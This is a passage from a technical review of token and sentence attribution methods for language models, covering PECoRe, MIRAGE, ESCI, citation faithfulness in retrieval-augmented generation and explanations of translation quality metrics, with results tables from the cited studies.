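When scores are normalized to a fixed total, including a special token changes every other token's score. Since version 0.6.0, Inseq has always included the start-of-text marker, if the model uses one, when it scores the generated side. If the marker has a raw score of 6 and two words have raw scores of 3 and 1, the words' shares are 0.3 and 0.1. Without the marker, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would select the first word only if the marker were excluded.

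Defaults can also change between versions. In version 0.3.3, Inseq's attention method averaged the heads of the last layer, while later documentation describes an average over all layers. In tests by Jantsch and colleagues, averaging over all layers did clearly better on reading comprehension.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution scores. Applied to text, it asks for:

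1. the model and the target
2. the unit that receives a score, how units were grouped, and any change made for display, such as dropping the sign
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a unit to be absent, or how the altered inputs were drawn
5. the path and number of points, or the way subsets were sampled
6. which mathematical properties hold, such as completeness
7. the approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
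8. a check that the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known ways in which the method can fail in this setting.

The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its worked examples are a credit-risk model and an image classifier. For generated text, a study should also report whether the model wrote the output or the researcher supplied it, which tokens stayed fixed, how special tokens were handled, and the software version.

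Sarpong and Commey also suggest investigating disagreement between two methods by first checking that they explain the same target and score the same units, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measuring each method's approximation error. The methods really disagree only if all of these match.

### Sorting methods by access

| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Weights and internal values | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, attention scores, AT2, Noiser |
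| Token probabilities | Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley sampling, ContextCite, ReAGent |
| Text only | MExGen with similarity measures, text-only LIME, ESCI |

Most methods in the middle row need the probability of a particular answer, which limits their use with closed models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, note that APIs reveal at best the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens. These can be enough to score a yes-or-no answer, but often not a paragraph-long one. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models, which gave users no log-probabilities.

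### Training a separate model to explain a closed one

Text-only LIME can take 1,000 calls for a single prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes ESCI, which moves these calls to the training stage. ESCI collects about 20,000 responses from the closed model and trains a small network to give a prompt and response a low number, called the energy, if they fit together. The network learns by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones, including fragments of prompts paired with fragments of other responses.

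A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen response sentence $y_T$. If $x_S$ is the selected part of the prompt, $x_R$ the rest and $m_i$ the weight on sentence $i$, training minimises

$$E(x_S, y_T) - E(x_R, y_T) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

ESCI is trained to select a small set of sentences that fit the response, leaving out those that don't. Once trained, it makes no further calls to the closed model, so it becomes more efficient than LIME after 20 prompts. But it needs new training for each model, and the tested versions were specific to one task.

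Rezaee and colleagues tested it on biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They measured how well a new biography supported the chosen sentence when the model saw only the selected facts, then subtracted the result when it saw only the others. A larger difference is better:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
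| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI performed nearly as well as LIME with much less computation per prompt. Rezaee and colleagues write that it beat the models' own explanations, but this is true only for Llama. For Gemma, the model's own explanations had the best result. When they used log-probability as the measure instead, simple word matching scored 0.725 on Llama, while ESCI scored 0.124. They attribute this to biographies that repeat the facts word for word.

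ESCI's scores describe which sentences tend to go together in the model's output. ESCI does not test how removing a sentence changes a particular answer, so it may select a sentence that fits the answer but had no effect on it.

### Can an open model explain a closed one?

Another way around the lack of access is to compute scores on an open model and assume that they also apply to the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested this assumption with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main dataset was BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. The target was the log-odds of the answer,

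$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x)$$

which needs only two log-probabilities from the API. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in $\ell$. They then measured how much of the variation in one model's scores another model's scores could explain, where 1 means all of it.

The median agreement between pairs of models was 0.451 for these attribution scores and 0.718 for the predictions themselves. Repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or higher, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement between models. The highest agreement, 0.826, was between two closely related open models, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B. For pairs that combined one of the five models Chlenski and colleagues ran themselves with one of the six they treated as closed, the median was 0.404 and the maximum 0.555. The six seem to include large Llama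 models whose weights are public. When they removed single words instead of sentences, the median over all pairs fell to 0.168.

Two models that both answer a yes-or-no question correctly give the same answer even if they rely on different input tokens, which explains part of the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions. When the correct answer was "yes", agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. When it was "no", agreement was 0.407 for predictions and 0.429 for attributions.

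An open model's attention weights were no substitute for other models' attribution scores. They explained less than 1% of the variation in those scores, although they agreed closely with other open models' attention weights (median 0.904). This comparison probably understates how well attention finds influential sentences, because a sentence can push the answer towards "yes" or "no", but attention weights are never negative and so can't show the direction.

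An open model can still stand in for a closed one when the evidence is concentrated in one place. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to find the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. In a third of the prompts, a single sentence gave the strongest support, and on those Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, it was right 47% of the time. They recommend measuring agreement on the task before relying on a stand-in, which requires some log-probabilities from the closed model. They have not tested the approach on open-ended text.

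## How are salient tokens selected without labelled examples?

An attribution method scores every token, so anyone who wants a list of salient tokens still has to decide where to cut. In the Oslo example, the context had fourteen tokens. "Oslo" scored 3.0, "Ben" 1.2, "in" 0.2, "lives" 0.1 and "Porto" −0.2, and the rest scored zero. Common rules select different tokens from these scores:

| Rule | Selected tokens |
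|---|---|
| Top 3 | Oslo, Ben, in |
| Top 5%, rounded up to one token | Oslo |
| Mean plus one standard deviation (1.12) | Oslo, Ben |
| Mean plus two standard deviations (1.93) | Oslo |
| Calibrated threshold, here 1.0 | Oslo, Ben |

Taking the top *k* tokens is the simplest rule, and Xiao and colleagues use a version of it for each generated token. The rule returns *k* tokens even if none of them mattered. Taking a fixed percentage instead selects more tokens as the context grows. For example, the top 5% of a 2,000-token context is 100 tokens.

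A threshold set at the mean plus one or two standard deviations adapts to the spread of the scores, but dividing every score by 100 leaves the selection unchanged. The rule therefore cannot distinguish a context that decided the answer from one that barely affected it. One very high score can also raise the threshold enough to exclude other tokens. If "Oslo" scored 6.0, the one-deviation threshold would rise to 2.07 and "Ben" would no longer be selected, although its score had not changed.

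A calibrated threshold is the fixed value that best reproduces human annotations on a small set of examples. It can select no tokens when all the scores are low. But it requires some labels, and a value that suits one model and scoring method may not suit another.

The choice of rule matters less when a few tokens score far higher than the rest, as they do in some recent measurements. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) measures how far the prediction of a word in Qwen-3.5-4B's reasoning text shifts when earlier words are removed one at a time. For the two words it plots, the shifts appear as isolated spikes, and the largest can come from words far back in the text.

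### PECoRe: which words depend on the context, and on what?

PECoRe, a method by Sarti and colleagues, has two steps. The first, context-sensitive token identification, selects generated tokens that depend on the context. The second, contextual cues imputation, selects the context tokens that influenced each of those tokens.

In the first step, the model translates a sentence with the preceding sentences as context. PECoRe then removes the context and feeds the model the same translation token by token, recording its predictions, so that the two runs stay aligned. In one example, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?", with a feminine "they") when it has the context. If it generated a new translation without the context, it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", and the words would no longer line up.

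At each position $i$, PECoRe compares the two probability distributions over the vocabulary. The measure that worked best is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$m_i = \sum_{v} P^i_{\text{ctx}}(v)\,\log\frac{P^i_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P^i_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

Suppose the model gives "elles" a probability of 0.9 and "ils" 0.1 with the context, but 0.2 and 0.8 without it. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. For "hôtel", the probability might be 0.95 with the context and 0.94 without it, a divergence of about 0.001. A threshold of one standard deviation above the sentence's mean would select "elles" but not "hôtel".

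The second step is contrastive attribution, with a foil that the model supplies itself. PECoRe keeps the translation up to the selected token, here "Sont-", and checks what the model would write next without the context, here "ils". It then scores each context token $c_j$ by a gradient norm:

$$a_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\, f\big(P_{\text{ctx}}, P_{\text{no-ctx}}\big) \big\rVert_2$$

The function $f$ can be a difference in probability or the KL divergence. With the KL divergence, the score measures how strongly a context token affects the shift of the whole distribution. Another threshold selects the cues. The result is a list of pairs, such as a feminine noun in an earlier sentence and the pronoun "elles". Nobody has to name the foil or choose which word to explain, which removes much of the manual work in contrastive attribution.

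### How well the pairs match human annotations

Of the 650 annotated English–French examples, 250 are film and television dialogues from SCAT+ in which "it" or "they" needs a masculine or feminine pronoun in French. The other 400 come from DiscEval-MT, a handmade corpus that also covers ambiguous words. For example, "bow" in "Hand me that bow" must be translated as "arc" after a sentence about shooting and "ruban" after one about wrapping.

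Sarti and colleagues trained three translation models to use earlier sentences. Their largest bilingual model, OpusMT Large, translated the ambiguous word correctly in 83% of the SCAT+ examples, but the context was necessary in only 58%. In the other 25%, the model got the word right without any context, for example because it defaults to masculine pronouns. An annotator would still mark a cue in those examples, although the model did not need one.

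KL divergence identified context-sensitive tokens as well as or better than measures that use only the probability of the generated word. Those measures did well where the context was necessary but worse on the full datasets, especially on ambiguous words. The context's share of the total gradient norm did poorly. A model can use the context in general without the context determining a particular word.

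Some of PECoRe's apparent errors were correct detections. It flagged "votre" (formal "your") and "toi" (informal "you") because the model had matched the formality of earlier sentences. The annotators had marked only gendered pronouns, so these detections counted as errors.

To test methods for finding cues, Sarti and colleagues first supplied the correct context-sensitive tokens. They compared the two contrastive gradient norms with averaged attention weights and the single best attention head. The gradient norms were the most robust across the datasets, but results varied widely from example to example. Choosing the best head requires annotations, so it can't be used as an unsupervised method and only shows the most that attention could achieve.

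Errors in the first step carry into the second. If PECoRe misses a token, it doesn't search for that token's cues, and if it flags a token wrongly, it finds spurious cues for it. As a hypothetical example, if the first step found 80% of the context-sensitive tokens and the second found 70% of their cues, PECoRe would recover only 56% of the token-cue pairs. When Sarti and colleagues ran both steps together, agreement with the annotators fell. It fell further on the pronoun examples, which resembled the models' training data, than on the ambiguous words, and it fell most for the best attention head. Tests that start from the correct tokens therefore overstate how well a method works in practice.

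The selection rule also affects the measured agreement. The main results use F1, which combines precision (the share of selected tokens that annotators had marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that PECoRe selected). F1 depends on the threshold, and Sarti and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. They use the area under the precision–recall curve as an upper bound, since it covers every possible threshold and so measures the quality of the ranking without requiring a choice of threshold.

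They then ran PECoRe on translations of unannotated Wikipedia text, with thresholds two standard deviations above the mean. In one sentence, the model used "elles" for a king and Madam Elizabeth, although French uses the masculine for mixed groups. PECoRe traced the error to the "mob of market women" in the previous sentence. In another, the model made an error that a test of pronouns alone would have missed. It turned the rugby score "26-00" into "26:00", and PECoRe pointed to the time "10:00" earlier in the text.

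A shift in probability shows that the context affected the output, but not that the model used it as evidence. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on a 2025 finding that a token tends to become more probable merely because it appears in the context. In one of the Wikipedia translations, a model made this kind of error. It mistranslated "reindeer" as "renards" ("foxes") and repeated the mistake in the next sentence, although it chose the correct "rennes" without the context.

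### Separating the source from what the model already knows

Before PECoRe, Xu and Durrett (2021) took a similar approach to summarisation in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*. They first tested whether the model needed the source to produce a word, then identified which part of the source the word came from. They also added a second comparison, which shows whether the model learned the word in general pretraining or in later training on summaries.

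For every token of a summary, they recorded three predictions. One came from BART, a pretrained language model, which saw only the summary so far. Another came from a version of BART fine-tuned to write summaries, again without the article. The last came from the fine-tuned model with the full article. They measured the distance between two predictions $P$ and $Q$ as

$$D(P,Q) = \sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

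This ranges from 0 to 2. For the "elles" example it is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Xu and Durrett found KL divergence unstable with a large vocabulary, but Sarti and colleagues later got their best results with it.

If both predictions made without the article were within 0.5 of the full model's, the token did not depend on the article. In news summaries from the XSum dataset, 17.6% of tokens met this condition. Many were function words, but some were names. After "Sadiq", the model wrote "Khan" with or without the article, while after "David" it needed the article to write "Cameron". For 69.6% of tokens, both predictions were more than 0.5 from the full model's, so the article affected the prediction.

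In another 2.1%, only the fine-tuned model came close without the article, which suggests that it had memorised phrases from the training summaries. One such phrase, "our series of letters from African journalists", opens 0.5% of those summaries. A comparison with and without the context, as in PECoRe, would show that the model could produce such a phrase without the article, but not where it had learned the phrase.

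Xu and Durrett computed attributions only for the summary tokens that depended on the article, and scored only the article's tokens. They recommend leaving out the summary written so far, because its most recent words always look relevant. To compare methods, they showed the model only the top-scored tokens or sentences, or hid those and showed the rest. Integrated Gradients did best, closely followed by gradient times input. Occlusion fell behind as they hid more tokens, possibly because it scores tokens by hiding them one at a time, which can miss redundant evidence.

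Some output tokens depend on a combination of input sentences. In an article about the rider Charlotte Dujardin, one sentence named her and the next reported that the coming Olympics would be her horse's last. The model assigned one word of its summary a probability of 0.63 when given both sentences, but 0.01 or less when given only one. The summary wrongly announced the retirement of the rider instead of the horse. A rule that kept only the top sentence would have hidden how the model combined the two.

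### MIRAGE: from tokens to citations

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question. Readers then want to know which document each sentence of the answer came from. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) adapted PECoRe to this task in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and named the method MIRAGE.

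MIRAGE computes the KL divergence $m_i$ for each answer token with and without the documents, and selects those where it reaches a threshold $m^*$. For each selected token $y_i$, it finds the foil $y_i^{\setminus c}$, the token the model would have written without the documents, and scores every document token:

$$a^i_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y_i) - p(y_i^{\setminus c})\big) \big\rVert_2$$

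Both probabilities come from the run with the documents. If the foil's probability came from the run without them, it would not depend on $c_j$ and would drop out of the gradient. MIRAGE keeps the document tokens that reach a second threshold $a^{i*}$ and cites the documents they belong to:

$$\text{citations}(y) = \bigcup_{i:\,m_i \ge m^*} \big\{\mathrm{doc}(c_j) : a^i_j \ge a^{i*}\big\}$$

One strongly influential token is therefore enough for a citation, and a sentence with no context-sensitive tokens gets no citation. MIRAGE needs two forward passes for the whole answer and one backward pass for each selected token. ContextCite needs no gradients, but its paper suggests at least 32 ablations, each requiring one forward pass.

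Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgements in XOR-AttriQA, a dataset of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Annotators had marked whether each retrieved document supported the model's answer. The dataset does not record the order of the documents, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them up to 200 times until the model reproduced its original answer. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples. They used another 142 examples for calibration.

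The competitor was TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters that judges whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The table shows average agreement with the annotators over the five languages:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| TRUE, original languages | 68.0% |
| TRUE, after translation into English | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, mean plus one standard deviation, top 3 | 79.0% |
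| MIRAGE, mean plus one standard deviation, top 5% | 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated threshold, top 3 | 84.8% |
| MIRAGE, calibrated threshold, top 5% | 86.7% |

The standard deviation and the calibration apply to the answer tokens, while "top 3" and "top 5%" apply to the document tokens. Without any labels, MIRAGE scored within a point of a much larger specialised model that also needed a translation system. Calibration added 3.3 points to the better version. Varying the percentage of document tokens selected between 3% and 20% had little effect on agreement, because most document tokens had low scores and a few had much higher ones.

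These results cover only answers the model could reproduce. On the full dataset, Qi and colleagues forced the model to give the recorded answer, considered one document at a time and used only the detection step. Agreement with annotators was 82.7% without calibration and 86.9% with it. Models trained to judge whether a document supports an answer did better, with up to 94.1% for a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2. A trained judge is therefore the better choice for predicting what annotators will mark when labels are available.

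### MIRAGE against citations the model writes

Asking the model to cite its sources is cheaper, but the models Qi and colleagues tested often forgot to. Zephyr β and Llama 2 Chat, both with 7 billion parameters, answered open-ended questions from the ELI5 dataset with five retrieved documents each. They left 54.5% and 62.4% of their sentences without a citation. Qi and colleagues deleted the citations, let MIRAGE add its own to the same answers and had TRUE judge both versions:

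| Model | Citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr β | Written by the model | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr β | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 | Written by the model | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Recall measures whether the cited documents together support a sentence, and precision measures whether each citation is needed for that support. MIRAGE clearly improved the citations for Zephyr. For Llama, it raised recall but added many unnecessary citations, so the overall gain was small. A sentence without citations scores zero on both measures, so part of MIRAGE's advantage comes from citing more often. Both models date from 2023 and had no special training in citation, so the comparison is weak evidence about current systems that have such training.

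MIRAGE and the models' own citations both did worse on short sentences. MIRAGE's threshold depends on the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a sentence, and Qi and colleagues expected this to affect short ones. They also suspect that scoring uncited sentences as zero lowered the results.

A disagreement between TRUE and MIRAGE shows how hard such citations are to judge. Asked about library alarms, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. The retrieved document explained only that a code can stop an alarm that is already sounding. Zephyr cited this document and TRUE accepted the citation, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this in MIRAGE's favour because the document does not support the sentence. But MIRAGE measures influence, so omitting the citation is correct only if the document had no effect on the sentence. Zephyr may have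 misread the document, and Qi and colleagues did not test for an effect by removing it.

### What agreement with annotators leaves out

The XOR-AttriQA annotators judged whether a document supported an answer, but they could not see whether the model had used it. If the model instead relied on what it learned in training, as in the earlier pandas example, a method that measures influence should not select the document, which would lower the method's agreement with the annotators.

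The 86.7% agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so it does not establish that the model relied on the cited text. High agreement does show that the citations will usually help a reader check the answer, and that the scores are not arbitrary. MIRAGE also starts from a measured change in the model's predictions, which support judges such as TRUE do not use.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected the statement. So a citation to a document that the model misread is never faithful, even if the document caused the statement. They call it post-rationalization when the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits.

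To find such cases, they tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each one to another document, and ran the model again. A bare phrase carries no information about the question, so they treated a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization.

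In 63–70% of cases, the new answer contained the same phrase. When it did, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. A relevant document may also have contributed to the answer in ways the test did not measure. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the added text could change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. The difference between 12% and 57% still suggests that the model often cites a document that is on topic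 and contains the right words, whether or not the answer came from it.

### Learning which words carry the meaning

Selection can also be part of training, which avoids setting a threshold on the scores afterwards. In *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023) estimated how much each word matters to the meaning of a sentence, rather than to one generated token. They trained one model to judge whether one sentence entails another and a second to recognise paraphrases. For each model, they trained an interpreter, a small network that hides as many words as possible while keeping the model's prediction nearly the same. A word's importance is the probability that the interpreter keeps it.

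Scores from one task were also useful on the other. When Javorský and colleagues removed the 30% of words that the entailment model's interpreter scored lowest, the paraphrase model's accuracy fell by 2.5 points, from 85.1% to 82.6%. Removing as many words at random lowered accuracy by 15.1 points. With half the words removed, accuracy was 78.0%, 18.3 points higher than after random removal.

Nouns, verbs and adjectives scored higher than articles and prepositions, so a fixed list of function words might also have beaten random removal. Javorský and colleagues did not compare their scores with any other measure of importance. However, the same word often scored very differently in different sentences, which a fixed list cannot reproduce. Some scores reflected quirks of the training data. The paraphrase model gave punctuation unusual weight, probably because some of its training examples contained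 two sentences and counted as paraphrases only if the other text also contained two.

The method needs no labels for word importance, but it needs labelled data for the underlying tasks, about a million sentence pairs for entailment and 474,000 for paraphrases. Javorský and colleagues tested it only in English. Its scores describe which words matter to models that compare sentences, and a language model that writes an answer from the same text may rely on other words. The scores are therefore better suited to shortening a text or finding its keywords than to tracing an answer to its evidence.

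## Can explaining a quality metric reveal which words are wrong?

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is from the source sentence and the translation alone. A model can rate the whole sentence or judge each word. Training a model to judge words requires translations in which bilingual experts have marked the errors, and this data is slow and expensive to produce. With attribution, a developer can instead train a model only on ratings of whole sentences, attribute its rating of a new translation to individual words, and treat the words that contributed most to a low rating as probable errors.

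Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2022) tested this idea in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*. They reasoned that people rate a translation by its errors, so a model that predicts those ratings well probably relies on the errors too. They call the approach semi-supervised because it still needs the sentence ratings.

Suppose one model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chat est noir" ("The cat is black"), and a second model rates the translation 0.40 out of 1. Masking "chat" raises the rating to 0.60, so leave-one-out gives the word a score of −0.20. The words with the most negative scores are the most likely to be errors, so a method with signed scores has to flip the signs before ranking words from most to least likely to be wrong. Attention weights and gradient norms are never negative, so they cannot show whether "chat" raised or lowered the rating.

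The missing sign is a problem for good translations, which may contain no errors. The top-scored words tended to be common ones, which are probably easy to translate, when the model of Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras rated a translation highly, and rare ones when it gave a low rating. A top-scored word is therefore evidence of an error only if the rating is low.

### The first results

Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, to predict human ratings of translations from 0 to 100. Professional translators had separately corrected the same translations, and any word they changed counted as an error. The table covers translations into English that people had rated below 70. It gives recall at top K, which for a translation with three errors is the share of the three highest-scored words that are errors.

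| Method | From Romanian | From Estonian | From Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Average attention | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Translation model's own probabilities | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Model trained on word labels | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The information bottleneck adds as much noise to the model's internal vectors as it can while preserving the prediction, and gives high scores to positions where it can add only a little. Integrated Gradients was the best attribution method for finding a single error. Its top-scored word was wrong in 84% of the Romanian sentences, 72% of the Estonian and 91% of the Nepali, compared with 36%, 38% and 62% for a randomly chosen word. The Nepali figures are high for every method because two-thirds of the words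 in those translations were errors.

LIME removes words from the text, while the other three attribution methods score the vectors inside the model. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras expected this difference to matter because a word is wrong only in relation to the source and the words around it, and a word's embedding doesn't contain that context. Scores from layers 9 to 11 of the model's 12 matched the error labels best, and the table uses layer 10.

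This choice has two drawbacks. Comparing layers on development data requires some word labels, so the method is not entirely unsupervised. Also, by layer 10, the vector at each position contains information from other words, so a high score at one position does not prove that the word itself lowered the rating.

### The Eval4NLP 2021 shared task

Counting every changed word as an error exaggerates the number of errors. One machine translation from Romanian read "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The translator who corrected it moved the date to the front, and the automatic comparison then labelled every word as wrong. Most annotators who looked for actual errors highlighted only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal".

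Those highlights come from a competition that Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. For each language pair, three or four annotators rated translations and highlighted the words in both languages that explained their ratings. A word counted as an error if most of the annotators had highlighted it.

The organisers measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.42 for Estonian source words to 0.67 for English words translated from Romanian. Earlier researchers reported lower agreement, 0.25 to 0.34, for a detailed scheme of error categories.

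Teams in the constrained track could not use word-level labels, while the unconstrained track allowed them. The organisers supplied sentence-level training data for Estonian–English and Romanian–English, but none existed for Russian–German or German–Chinese. These are the recall scores for errors in the translation:

| System | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
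|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST-Unbabel, trained on word labels | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| NICT-Kyoto, synthetic word labels | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| IST-Unbabel, constrained | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Token matching | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| LIME baseline | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| SHAP baseline | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

NICT-Kyoto, from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, won on three of the four language pairs. It entered the constrained track, but the team had trained its model on synthetic word labels. To make the labels, the team machine-translated texts that already had human translations, then aligned the machine and human translations. Its success supports the use of synthetic labels more than it supports attribution.

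IST-Unbabel, a team from a Lisbon university and a translation company, had the best overall results among systems not trained on word labels. In *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) compared nine ways to explain their rating model on Romanian validation data. Attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vectors reached a recall of 0.63, compared with 0.39 for Integrated Gradients, 0.36 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for LIME. Integrated Gradients had nearly tied with attention in the earlier study, which used a smaller model and a different implementation.

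The team also found that some single attention heads did better than averages. The best head in layer 18 ranked a wrong word above a correct one 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the average of that layer. But the team found these heads by checking them against word labels. This is a hidden use of labels, even though the model never trained on them, and the same is true of the best single head in the PECoRe tests.

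Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *COMETKIWI*, won a similar task the next year with an average recall of 0.486. Their score multiplies the attention weights $A$ of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ by the length of the gradient for that head's value vectors $V$:

$$A_{\ell,h}\,\big\lVert \nabla_{V_{\ell,h}} F \big\rVert_2$$

Here $F$ is the quality rating. They again used labelled development data to pick the five best heads. They also tried having the model learn a weight for each head during training. These weights can help identify useful heads for languages without word labels.

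The token-matching system in *Reference-Free Word- and Sentence-Level Translation Evaluation with Token-Matching Metrics* (Leiter, 2021) compares the vectors of the source words with those of the translated words and treats words without a close match as probable errors. Its metric calculates the rating from these similarities, so it needs neither human ratings nor a separate explanation method. On three of the four language pairs, the system worked much better than the SHAP baseline, which explained a related metric by masking words.

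### Explaining COMET

COMET and UniTE are metrics that can also read a human reference translation. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, compared explanations of both with error spans that experts had marked in English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English translations. The table gives average recall:

| Explanation | UniTE, source only | UniTE, reference only | UniTE, both | COMET |
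|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × gradient norm | 0.294 | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.295 |
| Attention | 0.254 | 0.301 | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Gradient norm | 0.221 | 0.261 | 0.257 | 0.250 |
| Similarity of word vectors | 0.262 | 0.314 | 0.309 | 0.352 |

The method in the last row scores each translated word by its similarity to the closest match in the source, the reference or both. For COMET, the best version used only the reference.

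The best explanation depends on how the metric processes its input. UniTE encodes the sentences together, so attention can connect a translated word to its counterpart. COMET encodes each sentence separately and combines them only at the end, so its attention weights contain no such connections. Rei and colleagues suggest that COMET may rely heavily on the reference and make little use of the source, since adding the source did not improve its explanations.

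Rei and colleagues also inserted serious errors into about 2,600 correct English translations from Chinese. The explanations found these errors more easily than the mostly minor ones in the expert data, and invented content was the easiest to find. But the explanations for COMET often missed wrong negations, names and numbers. The researchers think that encoding each sentence separately, as COMET does, gives two sentences similar vectors even when a number differs. Others had already found that COMET penalises such errors too little.

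If an explanation misses a wrong number, the weakness could be in the explanation instead of the metric. The best explanation of COMET compares word vectors, and two numbers can have similar vectors even if the metric's later layers distinguish them. Comparing the metric's ratings of a correct and an altered translation avoids this ambiguity. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) made this comparison for English and Greek with COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation. COMETKiwi rated the correct version higher in 99% of cases for both negation and names, but in only 89% for numbers and 72% for dates and times. Numbers are still a weak point, but negation and names are not, at least for this metric and language pair.

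### Does the metric rely on the words it highlights?

An explanation that agrees with human error marks is plausible, but the marked words may not have determined the metric's rating. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras therefore propose error detection as a benchmark for plausibility, not faithfulness.

In the COMET study, Rei and colleagues also computed the similarity of word vectors in XLM-R, the model that COMET's developers then trained on human ratings. Average recall was 0.331 with XLM-R and 0.352 with COMET. Most of the agreement with experts was therefore present before the model learned to rate translations, so it cannot be evidence of how COMET arrives at its ratings.

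An explanation can also differ from experts' annotations and still correctly show which words affected the metric's rating. COMET gave one German translation a low rating of 0.68, and the explanation highlighted several correct words, although the experts had marked only one serious error, the verb "griffen". Rei and colleagues consider the explanation faithful because many highlighted words fit a low rating. That is a reasonable guess, but changing the highlighted words and checking whether the rating rises would test it directly.

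The quality of the metric limits what a faithful explanation can find. Suppose a translation turns "1,500 people" into "15,000 people" and the metric gives both versions the same rating. A faithful method should give the number a score near zero, so the explanation misses the error. A method that highlights the number finds the error but misrepresents how the metric rated the translation.

The results fit this, though not perfectly. In the 2022 study, the rating model's correlation with human ratings was 0.84 for Romanian and 0.66 for Estonian. The recall of the best explanations was within 0.07 of that of the model trained on word labels for Romanian, but only within 0.18 for Estonian. About a third of the words were errors in both languages, but the languages differ in other ways.

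A strong metric also doesn't guarantee good explanations. On Romanian in the Eval4NLP task, the LIME baseline and IST-Unbabel's constrained system both explained models whose ratings correlated at 0.90 with human ratings, but the explanations' recall of the marked errors was 0.42 and 0.68 respectively. Low agreement with error marks can therefore come from the metric, the explanation method or both.

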